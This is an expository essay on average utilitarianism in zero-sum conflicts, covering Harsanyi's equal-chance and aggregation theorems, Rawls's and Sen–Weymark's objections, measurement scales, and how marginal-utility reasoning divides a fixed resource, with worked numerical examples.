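# Average utilitarianism when one person's gain is another's loss

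## Average welfare and three kinds of zero-sum conflict

Average utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another if and only if its mean welfare per person is higher. Like other utilitarian theories, it judges outcomes by how well people's lives go and gives everyone's welfare the same weight. Total utilitarianism, the better-known view, ranks outcomes by summed welfare instead. Philosophers mostly debate the two in cases where a choice changes how many people will ever live. But ranking by the average also has consequences for ordinary conflicts in which the same people exist whatever happens and one can gain only if another loses, such as when two patients need the only dose of a drug or two candidates want the same post.

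Both views are about which outcomes are better, and neither settles by itself what anyone ought to do. Someone could rank outcomes by average welfare and still hold that certain ways of raising the average, such as theft, are wrong.

### Welfare, utility and comparison

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about the value of populations, uses the term "well-being level" for an index of how good or bad a state of affairs is for someone. The index normally covers a whole lifetime, and the population includes everyone who is ever born, so making everyone now alive happier for a week barely changes the average. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in (pleasure, satisfied preferences, a list of good things), but the average is calculated the same way on any of these accounts.

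Utility is a number that represents something, and much confusion comes from not saying what. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that economists use the word both for a person's good and for the value of a function that represents her preferences, which by definition gives a higher number to whatever she prefers. The best-known function of this kind comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, one can assign numbers to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number.

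Broome gives an example to show that we need an argument before treating those numbers as amounts of welfare. Suppose the goodness of someone's day is just the number of hours she spends thinking about philosophy. If von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measured her welfare, a certain hour would be as good for her as a coin toss between two hours and none. But the certain hour is plausibly better, because risk to welfare may itself be bad. Her utilities for none, one and two hours might then be 0, 7 and 10. Now take two people like her. If one gets two hours and the other none, their mean welfare is one hour, the same as if each got one, but their mean utility is 5 rather than 7. So maximising average utility can differ from maximising average welfare, although Broome grants that a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi gives some support to treating utility and welfare as the same quantity.

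An interpersonal comparison is a judgement of how one person's welfare, gain or loss compares with another's. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) distinguishes comparisons of levels (Ann is better off than Ben) from comparisons of differences (this change does Ann twice as much good as it does Ben harm). In principle, we could compare differences without being able to compare levels.

### The average and the total

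Let there be n people, with welfare w₁, w₂, and so on up to wₙ. Then:

Total welfare: T = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Average welfare: A = T / n

If n is the same in every outcome, the total and average formulas give the same ranking, since dividing every total by the same positive number cannot change their order. Three people at 10, 4 and 4 have a total of 18 and an average of 6. The same three at 7, 6 and 6 have a total of 19 and an average of about 6.3, which is better on both measures. Total and average utilitarians therefore agree when the only question is who gets what among a given set of people.

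Average and total utilitarianism can rank outcomes differently when the number of people varies. Two people at 10 have an average of 10 and a total of 20; three people at 8 have an average of 8 and a total of 24. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, gives the total as the number of people times their average quality of life, so adding people can raise the total even when the average falls.

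In *The Methods of Ethics*, which first appeared in 1874 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004), Henry Sidgwick asked whether utilitarians should want the greatest total happiness or the greatest average. He thought that many utilitarians had overlooked the question. He assumed that human life on average contains more pleasure than pain, so adding people without lowering the average is clearly an improvement. When growth lowers the average, he argued, one must weigh the happiness of the additional people against what the others lose, and population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness reaches its maximum. Suppose a country could hold 10 people with a happiness of 10 each, 15 at 8, or 20 at 5. Average happiness is highest with 10 people, but total happiness is highest with 15, so Sidgwick would choose 15. He attributed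 the view that growth should stop where the average peaks to political economists of the school of Malthus.

Philosophers have continued to disagree about whether to maximise average or total welfare. Edgeworth's 1879 essay, *The Hedonical Calculus*, treated the size of the population as one of the unknowns in the problem of securing the greatest possible happiness, alongside the distribution of means and of labour. Sikora (1975), in *Utilitarianism*, lists John Rawls, Nicholas Rescher and C. D. Broad as preferring the average to the total, though Rawls rejected both in favour of his own theory of justice. Sikora also thinks there are considerable grounds for adding John Stuart Mill to the list. J. J. C. Smart favoured the total but, by Sikora's account, admitted that he did not know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise. More recently, *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (Pressman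 2015) defends the average at length, and *Utilitarianism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, counts the choice of the total among Sidgwick's errors. Greaves judges the average's difficulties over adding people to be at least as serious as the total's.

### What stays constant

People call a conflict zero-sum when one side's gain is the other side's loss. The two sides may be gaining and losing welfare, a resource, or a place in a ranking, and the effect on average welfare differs in each case.

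In a pure transfer, one person loses exactly as much welfare as another gains. Suppose Ann and Ben both have a welfare of 10, written (10, 10), and a change takes Ann to 20 and Ben to 0. The average is 10 before and after, so average utilitarianism ranks the two outcomes as equally good. This holds no matter who starts ahead. Greaves describes a transfer of 40 units from Jim, at 100, to Bob, at 20, which leaves both at 60 and the average unchanged. Most people would call that an improvement. The principle behind their reaction is the Pigou–Dalton condition, which says that moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one makes things better, as long as the two do not swap places. Broome notes that utilitarianism does not satisfy this condition.

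Sidgwick, too, noticed that the utilitarian formula "seems to supply no answer" when the choice is between different ways of dividing the same happiness among the same people, and he proposed to supplement it with a principle of equality. He thought the problem mattered in practice because estimates of happiness are so rough that two options will often look equal even if they aren't. But his principle works only as a tie-breaker. If Ann's gain is very slightly larger, so that the choice is between (10, 10) and (20.1, 0), the unequal outcome has the higher average, 10.05, and counts as an improvement even though it ruins Ben.

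When people compete for a fixed stock of a resource, the amount of the resource is constant but their total welfare can vary. Say there are ten doses of a painkiller, and each dose adds 3 to Ann's welfare or 1 to Ben's, starting from zero for both. Giving everything to Ann results in (30, 0), with an average of 15. An even split gives (15, 5), with an average of 10, and giving everything to Ben gives (0, 10), with an average of 5. Each dose that Ann takes is one that Ben goes without, so the conflict over doses is as strict as in a pure transfer. But the average depends on who gets the doses, and average utilitarianism favours giving them all to Ann. The example assumes that every dose does a given person the same amount of good. More often, each further unit of a resource adds less welfare than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility, and then the best division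 may lie between the extremes.

A positional good is a good whose value to its holder depends on how they rank relative to others. Suppose Ann and Ben work in the same office and one of them will be senior to the other, so either can rise only if the other falls. Being senior rather than junior is worth 6 to Ann and 2 to Ben. If Ann is senior, her welfare is 12 and Ben's is 7, for an average of 9.5. If Ben is senior, her welfare is 6 and his is 9, for an average of 7.5. Total welfare depends on who is senior because rank matters more to Ann. If it mattered equally to both, swapping places would transfer welfare between them without changing the average. A factory can relieve a shortage of painkillers by making more next year, but nobody can relieve the shortage of senior places, because one person can be senior only if someone else is junior.

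### What the numbers have to mean

All of these cases assume that Ann's and Ben's welfare are measured on the same scale. Without that assumption, the ranking by average welfare can depend on the choice of units. If Ben's welfare in the office case is restated in units a quarter of the size, his 7 and 9 become 28 and 36. Nothing in his life has changed, but the average is now 20 with Ann as senior and 21 with Ben as senior, which reverses the ranking. To rule this out, there has to be a fact, or at least a defensible judgement, about how Ann's gain of 6 compares with Ben's loss of 2. Sidgwick wrote that trying to maximise a sum of things that have no common measure would be "a mathematical absurdity".

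By contrast, a common starting point is unnecessary when the same people exist in every outcome. Adding 100 to both of Ben's original numbers changes the averages to 59.5 and 57.5, which are still two apart and in the same order. Nebel (2023) explains in *Ethics without numbers* that comparable gains and losses are enough for a utilitarian ranking of a fixed population. We don't need to know whether Ann is better off than Ben.

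Measurement theorists sort scales by how much information the numbers carry. An ordinal scale records only order. Nebel's example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which diamond's number is the sum of topaz's and gypsum's, though diamond is in no sense as hard as the two put together. An interval scale, like Celsius, also records how the differences between values compare, but its zero is a convention. A ratio scale, like grams, records both and has a natural zero.

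Averaging welfare makes sense on an interval scale that everyone shares. Nebel defines the average as the level from which people's differences cancel out, which requires no zero point. For people at 4, 6 and 11, the average is 7, since the differences are −3, −1 and +4. But when the number of people varies, comparing people's gains and losses is no longer enough. If Cat exists in only one of two outcomes, she has no gain or loss between them to measure, so we need to know how her level compares with Ann's and Ben's.

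Comparing totals across populations of different sizes also requires a total utilitarian to say where zero welfare lies. In the earlier example, two people are at 10 and three are at 8. Moving the zero of the scale up by 5 lowers the averages from 10 and 8 to 5 and 3, which leaves their order unchanged. But the totals fall from 20 and 24 to 10 and 9, so the larger population no longer has the higher total, because the shift subtracts 5 for each person. According to Greaves, zero is usually the threshold at which a life becomes worth living. Nebel lists other candidates, including the value of never existing and the level of a life that never gets better or worse over time. He objects that labelling a level "zero" isn't enough to make it zero welfare, just as water's freezing point is not the absence of temperature. He is unsure whether there is such a thing as a sum of welfare at all.

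Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems*, reached a related general result: avoiding impossibility theorems takes more information about welfare when populations vary than when they are fixed. Average utilitarianism doesn't need a zero level of welfare, which counts in its favour, but only to a limited extent. Nebel calls it the most obvious way to extend a utilitarianism of gains and losses to changing populations, but also "not very plausible". He also shows that one can build rival rankings from the same comparisons by measuring everyone's distance from some chosen level, without claiming that this level is zero welfare.

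It is unclear whether anyone can obtain the welfare numbers that averaging requires. Surveys ask people to rate their happiness from 0 to 10, and researchers average the answers. *The comparability of subjective scales*, from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that the answers are close enough to comparable because people interpret such a scale as they expect others to. Daniel Wodak has argued that nobody is entitled to assume that equal steps on the scale mark equal amounts of welfare. Larroulet Philippi (2023), in *Well-Being Measurements and the Linearity Assumption*, accepts this but replies that comparing averages may still be justified. The dispute is about self-reports, which fall short of measuring the lifetime welfare that the theory averages.

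The need for a common unit also explains why "zero-sum" in game theory is not the same as a pure transfer. A game is zero-sum (strictly, constant-sum) when the players' payoffs add up to the same number in every outcome. Those payoffs are normally von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the theorist may choose the unit separately for each player. For example, the theorist can score the office contest as 1 for whoever gets the senior post and 0 for the other. Each scale represents its player's preferences correctly, and the payoffs add up to 1 and average 0.5 whoever wins. Average welfare, however, was 9.5 if Ann won and 7.5 if Ben did.

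## The argument from not knowing who you will be

The strongest argument for average utilitarianism starts from the problem of bias. If a poor person recommends a distribution of income that heavily favours the poor, nobody else can tell whether she is being fair or looking after herself. If she didn't know whether she was rich or poor, she couldn't favour herself. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, use this example to introduce a thought experiment in which someone evaluates each society as if she had an equal chance of being any of its members. On standard assumptions about rational choice, she will prefer the society with the highest average utility.

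### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist William Vickrey had the idea first. In *Measuring Marginal Utility By Reactions To Risk* (1945), he proposed to measure how much utility people get from extra income by looking at which risks they take. He saw that maximising the sum of these utilities amounts to picking the economy a person would join if they were equally likely to land in any member's position. John Harsanyi turned the idea into a claim about morality in a short 1953 paper. He thought that the moral point of view gives equal weight to everyone's interests, and that a rational person who was equally likely to be anyone would have exactly the preferences of someone taking that point of view.

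Take two societies with the same three members. In the first, Ann, Ben and Cat each have 9. In the second, Ann has 25, Ben has 4 and Cat has 1. Assume for now that these numbers are both their welfare and their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The chooser's expected utility is:

First society: ⅓ × 9 + ⅓ × 9 + ⅓ × 9 = 9

Second society: ⅓ × 25 + ⅓ × 4 + ⅓ × 1 = 10

If she maximises expected utility, she picks the second society. Compared with the first, Ann gains 16 while Ben and Cat lose 13 between them, and the chooser accepts those losses because she is equally likely to be any of the three. With n people, her chance of being each one is 1/n, so her expected utility is (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n, which is the average utility.

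The argument turns a conflict between people into a decision that one person makes for herself. Most of us accept that someone may risk a loss for a larger gain. Ben can hardly complain that the chooser ignored him, since she took full account of the possibility of being Ben. The averaging of utilities comes from the ordinary theory of choice under risk, so nobody had to assume it at the start.

People want different things, so the argument needs some refinement. If the chooser imagines having Ben's income but keeps her own tastes, she learns little about how Ben's life goes for Ben. In Harsanyi's mature version, an "impartial observer" therefore compares pairs, each consisting of a state of society and a particular person's preferences, such as living in the second society as Ann, with Ann's tastes. The resulting theorem has three premises. First, the observer's preferences among gambles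 over these pairs obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Second, one arrangement of society is better than another exactly when the observer would prefer an equal chance of being each person in it. Third, if the observer were certain to be Ann, she would prefer whatever Ann prefers, which Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance. It follows that we can measure the value of a society by (1/n)(U₁ + … + Uₙ), where each U represents one person's preferences. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) reports that the economist Philippe Mongin denied that Vickrey's earlier theorem had any ethical significance, because it has nothing like the principle of acceptance.

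The 1/n in this formula means little until the observer has put everyone's utilities into a common unit, for instance by judging how being Ann at her best compares with being Ben at his. Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone has enough empathy for this, since Alice might take on some of the relevant features of Cleopatra or Shakespeare, but presumably not all of them. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepts that we will make significant errors, particularly about people from very different cultures, but argues that a judgement can easily be mistaken without being meaningless.

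### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's other main argument, published in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, doesn't rely on an imaginary chooser. By then many economists had given up the idea that social welfare is a sum of measurable individual utilities. Abram Bergson had recommended replacing the sum with a "social welfare function" whose mathematical form each person could choose to suit their own ethical judgements, but Harsanyi's theorem leaves much less freedom in choosing that form.

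The theorem is about prospects, which assign probabilities to possible outcomes. It relies on the four axioms of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.
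- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise is better than a gamble that gives B with that same probability and C otherwise, whatever C is.

Harsanyi's premises are that each person's ranking of prospects obeys these axioms, that the overall ranking obeys them too, and that the two kinds of ranking are connected by a Pareto principle. On this principle, if a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. The conclusion is that the overall value of any prospect p is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

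W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

Each weight a is positive, and the constant b makes no difference to the ranking. Harsanyi called the philosophical assumptions "almost trivial".

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs little mathematics. With two people, it goes roughly as follows. Put Ann and Ben each on a scale from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, and let V(a, b) be the overall value when Ann is at a and Ben is at b, with V(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two gambles on a fair coin:

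Together: on heads Ann gets a and Ben gets b; on tails both get 0.

Apart: on heads Ann gets a and Ben gets 0; on tails Ann gets 0 and Ben gets b.

In both gambles Ann has a half chance of a, and Ben has a half chance of b. The gambles are equally good for Ann and equally good for Ben, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. Since the overall ranking goes by expected value, ½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) equals ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b), so V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

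The remaining step uses the way that utility scales work. For Ann, having a for certain is as good as a gamble that gives her best outcome with probability a and her worst otherwise. If Ben is at 0 regardless, the Pareto principle makes these equally good overall, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Ben, and we get:

V(a, b) = a × V(1, 0) + b × V(0, 1)

This is a weighted sum. The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Ben, an assumption that Harsanyi made explicit only in 1992. Others have proved the theorem without it, but then the weights may not be unique.

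The pair of coin gambles also shows one way to resist the theorem. If a and b are the same level of welfare, "together" guarantees that Ann and Ben end up equal, while "apart" guarantees that one of them ends up ahead. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will say that "together" is better, although it is better for neither of them. Greaves acknowledges in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that believing equality has intrinsic value is a principled reason to reject this kind of Pareto principle. Other critics reject the axioms for the overall ranking, as Peter Diamond did in 1967 with an example about tossing a coin to decide who gets a good.

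Even if we accept all the premises, average utilitarianism doesn't follow, because the premises allow some people's utility to have more weight than others'. A ranking that counts Ann's utility five times as heavily as Ben's satisfies every premise. Harsanyi acknowledged this in 1955. He later chose the individual utility functions so that the weights came out equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies that choice.

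Gustafsson and Kowalczyk fill the gap with a principle of impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare, they are equally good. For example, Ann at 3 and Ben at 8 is as good as Ann at 8 and Ben at 3. Since overall value is a sum, raising Ann from 3 to 8 must add as much value as raising Ben from 3 to 8. This holds for every pair of levels, so the same function from welfare to utility works for everyone. The theorem now gives an unweighted sum, which ranks outcomes for a fixed population as the average does. The principle is hard to object to, but it presupposes that we can compare Ann's level of welfare with Ben's, whereas averaging over a fixed population needs only comparisons of gains and losses.

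The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose Ann bets Ben that a horse will win, and whoever wins the bet gains 10 units of welfare while the other loses 10. Ann is 90% sure that the horse will win, and Ben is 90% sure that it will lose. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the Pareto principle counts the bet as an improvement. But the bet only transfers welfare from one to the other, so the average stays the same. Mongin proved a general result of this kind in 1995. As Mongin and Pivato explain, if two people have different utility functions but agree about at least one comparison, the premises are consistent only if the two also have identical probabilities. An average utilitarian should therefore not accept the Pareto principle when people disagree about the facts.

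### From possible futures to other people

*Average utilitarianism must be correct?* (Goetz, 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a shorter argument for the same conclusion. Someone who maximises expected utility doesn't care how utility is spread over her possible futures, so she considers a coin toss between 10 and 0 as good as 5 for certain. An average utilitarian likewise considers one person at 10 and another at 0 as good as two people at 5. Goetz argued that these are the same type of ethical decision, so if the axioms are right for a person's futures, they are probably right for a society's members. In the comments, he concluded that one must either become an average utilitarian or stop defining rationality as maximising expected utility.

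He illustrated the choice with two friends in a nursing home, Betty and Veronica. You have one balloon to give away each day, and Veronica likes balloons a little more than Betty. Neither ever remembers who got the last one, so there is no resentment. If a balloon is worth 1.1 to Veronica and 1 to Betty, giving it to Veronica eight times out of ten produces 1.08 a day on average, while giving it to her every time produces 1.1, so maximising expected utility means Betty never gets a balloon.

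Many people will find that unfair, but another commenter changed the example so that Veronica has no food and Betty has bland food. Hardly anyone would then mind if Veronica got the extra ration every day. The commenter thought that people object to one person always receiving a good and the other never receiving it when the good is a luxury like a balloon, but not when it goes to someone in need.

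The main reply to Goetz was about the independence axiom. Wei Dai, another commenter, restated it for groups instead of gambles, so that if A is better than B, then A together with some further people C must be better than B together with C. Anyone who cares about equality will deny this. Suppose someone cares only about the gap between the best-off and the worst-off. She prefers two people at (2, 2) to two people at (8, 10), because the gaps are 0 and 2. Now add a third person at 9 to each group. The gap is now 7 in the first group and still 2 in the second, so she prefers the second. Her preference is extreme but not incoherent, and a milder concern for equality can cause the same kind of reversal. Another commenter, gjm, added that applying the axiom to people basically assumes the controversial part of what Goetz wanted to prove. Goetz agreed with both comments but kept his conclusion.

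I would put the difference between futures and people this way: only one of a person's possible futures will happen.

Only one outcome of a gamble happens, and the others can't make it better or worse, which is a good reason to ignore them when comparing what remains. But Ann's and Ben's lives both happen, so how they compare is a fact that someone can reasonably care about. This objection is weaker against Harsanyi, who applied independence only to gambles and derived the adding up of welfare across people from the Pareto principle.

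Harsanyi also endorsed a theorem, first proved by Marcus Fleming in 1952, that assumes something like Wei Dai's translated axiom outright and doesn't use probability. Its main premise, separability, is that if two outcomes differ only in their effects on two people, which outcome is better doesn't depend on how anyone else is doing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find this plausible because the comparison then depends only on the people affected. An egalitarian will answer that whether a gain for Ann makes society more or less equal also depends on everyone else's position.

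One can also question independence for a single person. In a comment on Goetz's post, gjm asked whether it is obviously irrational to want less variance in one's outcomes. Expected utility theory allows a person to dislike risks to her money, or even to her welfare, but not risks to her utility. Anyone who finds that too strict can take the other side of Goetz's dilemma and give up maximising expected utility.

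### Rawls's objections

John Rawls also thought that we should choose principles of justice without knowing who we are, behind what he called a veil of ignorance, so he had to explain why people in that position wouldn't choose average utilitarianism. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971) covers the reasoning that leads to that view in one section and the view's difficulties in the next.

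One difficulty is justifying the equal probabilities. Harsanyi relied on Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, under which we treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. Rawls objected that not knowing who you will be is different from knowing that you have an equal chance of being each person. But we can stipulate equal chances as part of the thought experiment. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk treat them as an expression of impartiality, and call Rawls's grounds for excluding probabilities spurious. Mongin and Pivato think this defeats the purpose of the exercise, which was to rely as much as possible on ignorance and as little as possible on ethical premises. If the observer instead forms her own probabilities, she will generally give people unequal weight, and different observers will rank societies differently. Stipulating equal chances seems better,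 since few opponents of average utilitarianism deny that everyone should count equally.

Rawls also rejected maximising expected utility behind the veil. He thought people there would want to rule out results they could not accept, and would follow the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. In the earlier example, maximin favours the society where everyone has 9 over the one where Cat has 1. Caution is understandable in someone choosing her whole life with no chance to try again, but maximin also favours (9, 9, 9) over (1000, 1000, 8), which is hard to defend as a rational choice for someone equally likely to be any of the three.

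Someone who rejects the average need not accept maximin, because there are rules in between. Gajdos and Kandil, whose work Mongin and Pivato describe, derived one that averages the minimum utility and the sum of utilities. It scores the equal society at (9 + 27) / 2 = 18 and the unequal one at (1 + 30) / 2 = 15.5, so it ranks the equal society higher, as Rawls does. But unlike maximin, it scores (1000, 1000, 8) far above (9, 9, 9).

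A further objection is that Harsanyi's observer sets aside all her preferences, not just the ones it makes sense to ignore when judging how to distribute income, such as a taste for luxuries. Mongin and Pivato compare this to giving up one's personal identity, after which it is unclear who is making the judgement. Harsanyi answered that people have "moral" preferences as well as personal ones, but Mongin and Pivato think this begs the question. They say Rawls was probably the first to raise the problem against Harsanyi, though his own veil of ignorance faces a version of it. The aggregation theorem avoids the problem because it doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else.

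### Whether utility measures welfare

So far the numbers for Ann, Ben and Cat have stood for both welfare and utility. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi never justified treating these as the same. Suppose that the numbers in the example are amounts of welfare, and that everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of her welfare:

| | Welfare | Average welfare | Utility | Average utility |
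|---|---|---|---|---|
| First society | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Second society | 25, 4, 1 | 10 | 5, 2, 1 | 2.67 |

The chooser now picks the first society, although the second has the higher average welfare. She is still maximising expected utility, and Harsanyi's premises all still hold. But the square root rises fastest at low levels of welfare, so the premises now support a version of the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

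People's choices between gambles don't show that utility and welfare coincide. Suppose someone prefers $500 for certain to a coin toss between $1,000 and nothing, and her utilities for nothing, $500 and $1,000 are 0, 0.6 and 1. The first $500 seems to do her more good than the second, since it adds 0.6 rather than 0.4. But if we cube her utility for every gamble, the new numbers rank all the gambles in the same order. The three amounts now get 0, 0.216 and 1, so the second $500 seems to do her more good. Unlike the cubed numbers, the original numbers make the utility of each gamble equal to the expected utility of its outcomes, but the axioms don't imply that the original numbers also measure how much good each outcome does her.

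Harsanyi never really answered this. He complained that maximising people's utilities while refusing to call them welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves tries to give him a better answer, arguing that Sen and Weymark assume "well-being" already referred to one precise quantity, when it may not have. Someone moving cube-shaped packages might ask whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. We know which packages are bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Similarly, people who talked about well-being before the 1940s may have known which lives were better than others without having settled what made one difference in well-being twice another. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to settle it by using von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, much as physicists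 after Einstein had to decide which of two quantities to call "mass".

Greaves offers this account of the word's earlier meaning only tentatively, and she accepts that without some further assumption Harsanyi's theorems support at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several other ways to measure welfare, including counting the smallest noticeable increases in pleasure and asking how many years in one condition are as good as a single year in a better one. The most general method is to compare changes directly. An outcome is halfway between two others if moving up to it from the worse one is as good as moving from it to the better one. If we can make such judgements without thinking about gambles, Sen and Weymark's question has an answer, and it might not support Harsanyi. In Broome's example of the hours spent on philosophy, the quantity is clear without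 any mention of risk.

Getting from the theorem to utilitarianism about welfare requires what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is at least as good for someone as another if and only if its expected welfare is at least as great. His philosophy example counts against this, since an hour for certain seemed better than a coin toss between two hours and none. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest some indirect support for the hypothesis. Given impartiality and the rest of the theorem, the same attitude to risks to welfare must be correct for everyone, and neutrality stands out among the candidates because it is symmetric. That seems a rather weak reason to accept something so demanding. Mongin and Pivato note that the critics' argument is also incomplete, since it shows only that utility might not measure welfare, not that it doesn't.

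The dispute affects how harsh average utilitarianism is in a zero-sum conflict. Suppose Greaves is right and we define welfare by people's choices among gambles. Then taking Ann from 10 to 20 and Ben from 10 to 0 is a pure transfer only if a coin toss between 20 and 0 is as good for a person as 10 for certain. If 0 is a ruined life, the prize at 20 would have to be very large to make up for the risk. Average utilitarianism still ranks (20, 0) and (10, 10) equally, but the numbers already reflect how bad it is to risk ruin. If welfare is separate from those choices, average utilitarianism lacks this defence, and the equal-chance argument may well support a view that gives priority to Ben.

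### Whether the chooser will exist

These arguments all hold the number of people fixed, so they support the total as much as the average. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present Harsanyi's theorems as a case for summing welfare. An argument for the average over the total has to extend the thought experiment to societies of different sizes, and the result depends on whether the chooser may assume that she will exist.

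A chooser must pick between a society of two people with welfare 10 each and one of three people with welfare 8 each. If she is certain to be a member of whichever society she picks, her expected welfare is 10 in the smaller and 8 in the larger, so she picks the one with the higher average. But if she is equally likely to be any of ten possible people, and those who don't exist get 0, her expected welfare is 2/10 × 10 = 2 in the smaller society and 3/10 × 8 = 2.4 in the larger, so she picks the larger. In general, with M possible people, her expected welfare is the society's total welfare divided by M. Since M is the same for both societies, she picks the one with the higher total.

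This second version depends on the value given to not existing. If not existing counts as 5 instead of 0, her expected welfare is (2 × 10 + 8 × 5) / 10 = 6 in the smaller society and (3 × 8 + 7 × 5) / 10 = 5.9 in the larger, so she again prefers the smaller. A total utilitarian who uses the argument must therefore explain why not existing should count as zero welfare. The average utilitarian avoids the question by assuming that the chooser exists.

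That assumption is natural enough, since the chooser was supposed to be ignorant of which person she is, not of whether she exists, and many philosophers doubt that never existing can be better or worse for someone. But the assumption also makes the chooser indifferent to how many people live. If Cat would have a good life in one society and would never be born in the other, the chooser doesn't count Cat's absence as a loss, because she is sure that she won't be the one missing. A total utilitarian will say that the thought experiment was meant to remove exactly this kind of bias, and an average utilitarian will reply that there is nobody for the chooser to be biased against. Each side has to settle whether possible people count before setting up the thought experiment, so the equal-chance argument can't show which side is right.

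## How average utilitarianism divides a fixed stock

When the number of people is fixed, average and total utilitarians agree about every division of a resource, so what economists and philosophers have written about maximising total welfare also applies to average welfare. In the earlier example, all ten doses of the painkiller went to Ann because her tenth dose did her as much good as her first. With diminishing marginal utility, the best division usually gives everyone something.

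### Equalising the last unit

Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 units of a resource between them, and x units give either of them a welfare of √x. If Ann has 80 units and Ben has 20, their welfare is 8.94 and 4.47, for an average of 6.71. Moving one unit from Ann to Ben lowers her welfare by about 0.06 and raises his by about 0.11, so the average rises. Each further unit raises the average by less, until it reaches its maximum of 7.07 when both have 50 units.

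Economists call the welfare that one more unit would add a person's marginal utility. If Ben's marginal utility is higher than Ann's, moving a small quantity q from her to him changes the average by about q × (Ben's marginal utility − Ann's marginal utility) / n, which is more than zero. A division can therefore be the best one only if no transfer of this kind remains. When everyone has a share, that means:

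u₁′(x₁) = u₂′(x₂) = … = uₙ′(xₙ)

The function u₁ gives the first person's welfare at each share, and u₁′ is her marginal utility at that share. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) calls the equality of everyone's marginal utilities "utilitarian equality". He reports that some utilitarians see it as the right way to treat everyone's interests equally, since nobody's last unit would do more good if someone else had it.

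The rule finds the best division only if marginal utility diminishes. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same infection, a cure takes ten pills, and there are only ten pills. After an even split, one more pill would do nothing for either, so their marginal utilities are equal, but neither recovers. It would be better to give all ten pills to one of them. Sen notes that the rule also needs restating when welfare changes in jumps. One should then keep making transfers until no further transfer would benefit the gainers more than it harms the losers.

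### Equal shares for people who are alike

If everyone has the same utility function and it has diminishing returns, equal marginal utility means equal shares. This is the standard utilitarian argument for redistribution. A rich person loses less welfare from giving up some money than a poor person gains from receiving it. The argument doesn't assume that equality is good in itself. Sen calls the result "egalitarianism by serendipity", because equal welfare is only a by-product of equalising marginal utility.

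Incomes are not a fixed stock, because taxing people may lead them to produce less. Suppose Ann starts with all 100 units, and every unit taken from her yields only half a unit for Ben. Average utility is highest, at 6.12, when about 33 units are taken from Ann, leaving her with 67 and Ben with 17. Continuing until they have equal amounts would leave each with 33 and lower the average to 5.77. In Sen's version of the rule, transfers should stop when the gainers' marginal gain equals the losers' marginal loss, after allowing for any effect on total income.

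### Lerner's argument from ignorance

People differ in how much welfare they get from a given income. The economist Abba Lerner argued in *The Economics of Control* (1944) that equal shares are still the best policy if nobody can tell who benefits most. For example, one person might get √x units of welfare from x units of income while another gets 2√x. We don't know which is which, and the two possibilities are equally likely.

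If we give each of them 50 units, the average is 10.61 no matter which person is more efficient. If we instead give 80 to one and 20 to the other, the average is 11.18 when the more efficient person gets the 80, a gain of 0.57, and 8.94 when the other person does, a loss of 1.66. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected average is only 10.06. Because of diminishing returns, the loss from guessing wrong is greater than the gain from guessing right.

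Equivalently, each person's expected welfare from x units is ½ × √x + ½ × 2√x = 1.5√x. The two people are therefore alike for this decision, and equal shares follow as before. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called the proof "interesting and elegant" and pointed out that it works even though we can't directly compare different people's satisfactions. The proof still assumes that there is a fact about who gains more, even if we don't know it.

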